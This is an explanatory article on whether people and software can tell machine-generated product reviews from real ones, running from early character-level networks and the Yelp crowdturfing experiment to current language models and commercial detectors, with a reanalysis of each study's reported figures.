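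Later researchers looked for sentiment in combinations of units instead, which they call directions. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that removing one such direction reduced a model's above-chance accuracy by 76%. The same study found a unit in GPT-2 small, an early Transformer, that responds to negative words after contractions such as "didn't". The paper describes such examples as anecdotal, but they begin to explain how a network handles negation, which the beer paper's plots could not.

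Even a sentiment direction captures only part of the difference between praise and complaint. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative accounts of the same events in different tones and for different audiences, and compared the internal states of three current models. All three had a consistent sentiment direction. When the researchers removed it, 83% to 91% of the size of the difference between the positive and negative versions remained, and part of what remained depended on the tone and the intended reader.

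## Can people or software tell generated reviews from real ones?

Lipton, Vikram and McAuley presented the beer network as a useful tool and did not discuss fraud. Lipton and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the network captured the style of nearly 1,000 reviewers "despite forging unique reviews", apparently meaning only that the reviews were new. In a December 2015 KDnuggets article, Lipton called the output convincing, though his sample, a one-star review of a lager, describes the smell as "skunky and skunky". He also announced an online demonstration.

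Lipton and Charles Elkan introduced the network to a wider readership in IEEE Spectrum's *Playing the Imitation Game with deep learning* (2016). The title refers to Alan Turing's "imitation game", a test of whether a machine can pass for a person. The magazine's summary of the article focuses on how the program works and does not mention fake reviews. It describes a generated review of a beer that smells of raspberries, and notes that the software has no concept of words and that its reviews can be "coherent (or incoherent)". Researchers worried about fraud soon began to test whether generated text could fool readers and software.

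### Hovy's Trustpilot reviews

Hovy (2016), in *The Enemy in Your Own Camp*, generated reviews of online businesses with a 7-gram model, a much simpler program than the beer network. It chooses each word according to how often that word followed the previous six in real reviews. Hovy built the model from about 111,000 Trustpilot reviews that came with the reviewer's age and gender. His paper does not cite the beer paper.

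Hovy generated reviews in two ways. In the plain version, he generated text without regard to the reviewer or the business and assigned each review a random age, gender and business category, so one "hotel" review was about printer toner. In the conditioned version, he chose the gender, age and category first and then generated text to suit them.

He then trained a classifier to separate real reviews from fake ones using words and short phrases. In some tests it also saw the reviewer's details and the business category. Hovy measured its performance with F1, which combines two rates. Precision is usually the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of fakes that the detector catches:

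F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Reviews in the test | What the classifier saw | F1, plain version | F1, conditioned version |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real, 1,600 fake | Text only | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| 10,000 real, 1,600 fake | Text and details | 92.4 | 88.9 |
| 10,000 real, 10,000 fake | Text only | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| 10,000 real, 10,000 fake | Text and details | 88.4 | 77.4 |

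Hovy concluded that conditioned reviews are considerably harder to detect, but this is true only when the classifier sees the details. On text alone, conditioned reviews were slightly easier to detect when half the reviews were fake, and there was no significant difference when fakes were rarer. Unconditioned reviews were easier to detect when the classifier saw the details because those details were random and could contradict the text, as in a hotel review about toner. The experiment shows that mismatched details expose a fake, but not that conditioning makes the text itself more convincing.

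The scores are also less impressive than they look. Hovy called a fake that fools the judge a "false positive", so his F1 scores seem to measure how well the classifier found real reviews, not fakes. If so, a classifier that called every review real would score 92.6 in the test with 1,600 fakes, higher than any of his results there. In the test with equal numbers of real and fake reviews, it would score only 66.7, so his classifier had clearly learned to tell them apart to some extent.

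Hovy also showed 100 real and 100 conditioned reviews to 76 people recruited online, who were told nothing about where the reviews came from. They answered "real" 87% of the time. Their F1 was 63.9 on text alone and 65.3 with the details, while random answers with the same share of "real" would have scored about 63.5. These figures imply that the judges accepted roughly 89% of the real reviews and 85% of the generated ones. They could hardly tell the difference, but a 7-gram model has an advantage here because it builds its reviews from phrases that real people wrote.

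In *Best Dinner Ever!!!* (2016), Bartoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues used an LSTM to generate restaurant reviews for a chosen rating and type of restaurant. They mixed these with real reviews and showed them to people who did not know that any were machine-made or what the study was about. This is closer to how customers read reviews than a test in which people look for fakes. The researchers concluded that generated reviews could manipulate readers' opinions.

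Work on recommendation continued alongside work on fraud and sometimes drew on it. *Automatic Generation of Natural Language Explanations* (2017) describes a character-level network that generates reviews to explain recommendations. Like the beer network, it receives ratings with every character. The paper cites Bartoli's fraud study for the advantages of generating text by character.

### The Yelp experiment

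*Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, by Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017), is the clearest link between the beer network and research on fraud. Crowdturfing means paying large numbers of people to post fake content. The researchers wanted to know whether a network could replace the paid writers. On one forum they checked, a fake Yelp review cost about $20.

They cited the 2015 beer paper among the work whose network settings they had examined, and again as one of the three studies closest to their own. They noted that it did not consider an attacker. Their character-level LSTM had two layers of 1,024 units, the same size as the GCN, though they chose the settings through their own experiments. It had no auxiliary input, so to get five-star reviews, they trained it only on about 617,000 five-star reviews. A separate program then adapted the generated text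 to a particular restaurant.

Yao's group first tested the generated reviews with their own classifier, which used 77 measures of language, such as sentence length and the share of positive words. They trained it on reviews that Yelp had filtered out, which they treated as fake, and on reviews that Yelp had not. They did not test Yelp's own filtering software, although Scientific American's *Could AI Be the Future of Fake News and Product Reviews?* reported that it had difficulty with the fakes. In the hardest test, the classifier caught 58% of the generated reviews, but only 18% of the reviews it flagged were generated. Flagging reviews at random would have been right 12% of the time, because 12% of the reviews were generated. By these figures, the classifier also flagged about 35% of the real reviews. The fakes it was trained on were probably almost all written by people, so it had little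 chance to learn what a network's text looks like.

A plagiarism checker also failed to tell generated reviews from real ones. When the researchers set it to let through 95% of real reviews, 96% of the generated ones also passed. This suggests that the network was not simply copying its training data.

For the human test, Yao and colleagues collected 600 survey responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. One worker could complete several surveys, so there may have been fewer than 600 workers. Each survey showed 20 reviews of one restaurant, zero to five of them generated, and asked the worker to mark the fakes. At the temperature that made generated reviews hardest to spot, workers caught 16.2% of them, and 40.6% of the reviews they marked were generated.

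The workers identified generated reviews better than chance, although the researchers called the reviews "effectively indistinguishable" from real ones and Fortune (2017) told its readers they were "nearly impossible to detect". On average one review in eight was generated, so marking reviews at random would have been right about 12.5% of the time. The workers were right for 40.6% of the reviews they marked. The figures imply that they marked only about 3% of the real reviews, so a generated review was nearly five times as likely to be marked. The workers noticed some difference, but they rarely trusted it enough to call a review fake. They were also more sensitive to repetition than to small mistakes in spelling or grammar.

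In a second round of 400 surveys, workers rated the usefulness of the reviews they believed to be real. Generated reviews averaged 3.15 out of 5 and real ones 3.28. The comparison leaves out the generated reviews that workers had identified as fake, which were presumably the worst. The ratings also measure only how useful a review seems, and a generated review has no real value to a customer because it describes a meal nobody ate.

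### Running in reverse as a defence

Yao and colleagues then built a much better detector. They trained one character-level network on generated reviews and another on real reviews, and compared the probabilities that the two networks gave to each character of a new review. If P_G comes from the network trained on generated reviews and P_R from the one trained on real reviews, the score for a review of N characters is

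(1/N) Σₜ log [P_G(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / P_R(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

The program flags the review as fake if the score is above zero.

This method uses the same reasoning as running the beer network in reverse, but with two labels, "generated" and "real", instead of 1,000 authors. The sum is the review's log-likelihood under "generated" minus its log-likelihood under "real", and dividing it by N does not change its sign. A cutoff of zero is correct if both labels are equally common. If only 12% of reviews were generated, then by Bayes' rule the sum would have to exceed log(0.88/0.12), or about 2, before a review was more likely to be generated than real. Yao's group used two networks, but a single GCN with the source of the review as its auxiliary input could make the same comparison. They did not cite the beer paper for this method, and comparing likelihoods is standard in statistics, so there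 is no evidence that they took the idea from it.

The method works because a network of limited size can't learn every pattern in its training data. The character sequences it generates therefore differ slightly from those in human writing, even when the sentences look normal. These small differences add up over many characters, as with the beer network's labels, so the detector does better on longer reviews.

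Trained on 120,000 generated and 120,000 real reviews, the detector had precision above 0.98 and recall above 0.97 at every temperature. On the most varied text, its F1 was 0.98. The classifier with 77 measures had an F1 of 0.55 on that text, even after the researchers retrained it on generated reviews. With only 1,000 generated examples for training, the new detector's F1 fell to 0.80. Ignoring reviews under 300 characters raised it to 0.86.

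These tests used equal numbers of real and generated reviews, so precision was higher than it would be on most websites. With a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97, the detector wrongly flags about 2% of real reviews. If only 1% of a site's reviews were generated, about two-thirds of the reviews it flagged would be real.

The detector also needs examples of the attacker's output. Yao and colleagues argued that evading it with a larger network would require much more computation: doubling the generator from 1,024 to 2,048 units lowered the detector's F1 by only 2.7% but increased training time by 435%. However, Ben Zhao, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that searching for such flaws was "just a short-term fix", because better hardware and more data would eventually produce text that nobody could distinguish from human writing. The argument about computation is weaker now,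 since a fraudster no longer has to train a network.

### Evidence outside the text

In response to the study, Yelp told Engadget that its software uses "many signals beyond text-content alone" to decide which reviews to recommend (*AI writes Yelp reviews that pass for the real thing*, 2017). The objection is fair, because Yao and colleagues had deliberately left out information such as a reviewer's history, reputation and internet address.

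Hovy's results give Yelp's argument some support. When half the reviews were fake, adding the details raised his classifier's F1 from 72.8 to 88.4 on the plain reviews, but only from 75.5 to 77.4 when the details matched the text. Extra information is most useful when it is hard to fake, and years of activity on an account are harder to fake than an age and a gender.

*Combat AI With AI* (2023) reports that restaurant reviews flagged by a detector as machine-generated tended to come from users with less established reputations and to be about restaurants with fewer visits in mobility data. The pattern is plausible, but it depends on the detector having flagged the right reviews.

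### Current language models

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Weiyao Meng and colleagues at the University of Nottingham showed 50 reviews of home and kitchen products to 288 adults in Britain. Half were real Amazon reviews and half were written by OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. The participants knew they were looking for AI-generated text and were right 50.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

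The results are easier to compare with the earlier experiments when they are given as the share of each kind of review that people called fake. The figures for Hovy's study and the figure for real reviews in Yao's study are estimates from the published scores.

| Study | Generator | Generated reviews called fake | Real reviews called fake |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hovy | 7-gram model | about 15% | about 11% |
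| Yao and colleagues | Character-level LSTM | 16.2% | about 3% |
| *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* | ChatGPT o1 | 35.8% | 34.2% |

The British participants were much more suspicious than Yao's workers, but almost equally suspicious of real and generated reviews. Better generators are probably the main reason, though the tests also differed. Yao's workers could compare 20 reviews of the same restaurant, while the British participants judged one review at a time. The British participants also tended to call highly rated reviews fake, which helped them identify generated reviews but misled them about real ones.

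Balázs Kovács also found that people could not pick out Yelp-style reviews generated by ChatGPT, according to AAU, an association of American universities. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports the same result for news, based on 2,318 judgments of text from six families of language models. Frequent users of language models may be an exception. Research summarised in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) found that training raised people's accuracy only to about 55%, but that people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-generated non-fiction very well. In the Nottingham study, however, familiarity with language models made no difference. The Amazon reviews in its sample averaged only 30 words, which may be too little text for even an experienced reader to judge.

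Meng's group also gave the 50 reviews to seven chat models, which did no better than people, with accuracy ranging from 35.6% to 50%. Grok-3 classified every review as real, and ChatGPT o1 recognised its own reviews only once in 75 attempts. The researchers say in the paper's subtitle that fake reviews are indistinguishable to "humans and machines", but they tested only general-purpose chat models, not software trained to detect generated text.

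Trained detectors do far better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and one open-source model. Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers work, says the test set contained about 2,000 human passages, including consumer and restaurant reviews, and AI versions from four language models. The best detector, Pangram, generally made errors on less than 1% of short texts, as The Decoder reported, although it missed 2% of the restaurant reviews generated by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other commercial detectors had trouble with very short texts. The open-source detector wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text in some genres, according to a 2025 BFI research brief of the same name. Zhao's prediction has therefore largely come true for human readers, but not yet for the best software.

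Detection is much harder when a person and a language model both contribute to the text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tests detectors on reviews of academic papers, which are usually much longer than product reviews. One detector, Pangram, identified 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none that people had written alone. But all the detectors struggled with reviews that a person had written and a language model had polished.

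The same problem arises on shopping sites, where a customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up an honest review. A detector can estimate whether a model produced the words, but not whether the customer bought the product. Fraudsters can also still pay people to write fake reviews. In 2017 Zhao knew of no case of anyone using AI to fake reviews. By 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission was accusing the company behind the writing tool Rytr of offering a service that could fill the market with fake reviews, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* Meng and colleagues concluded that review sites need trustworthy proof of purchase.
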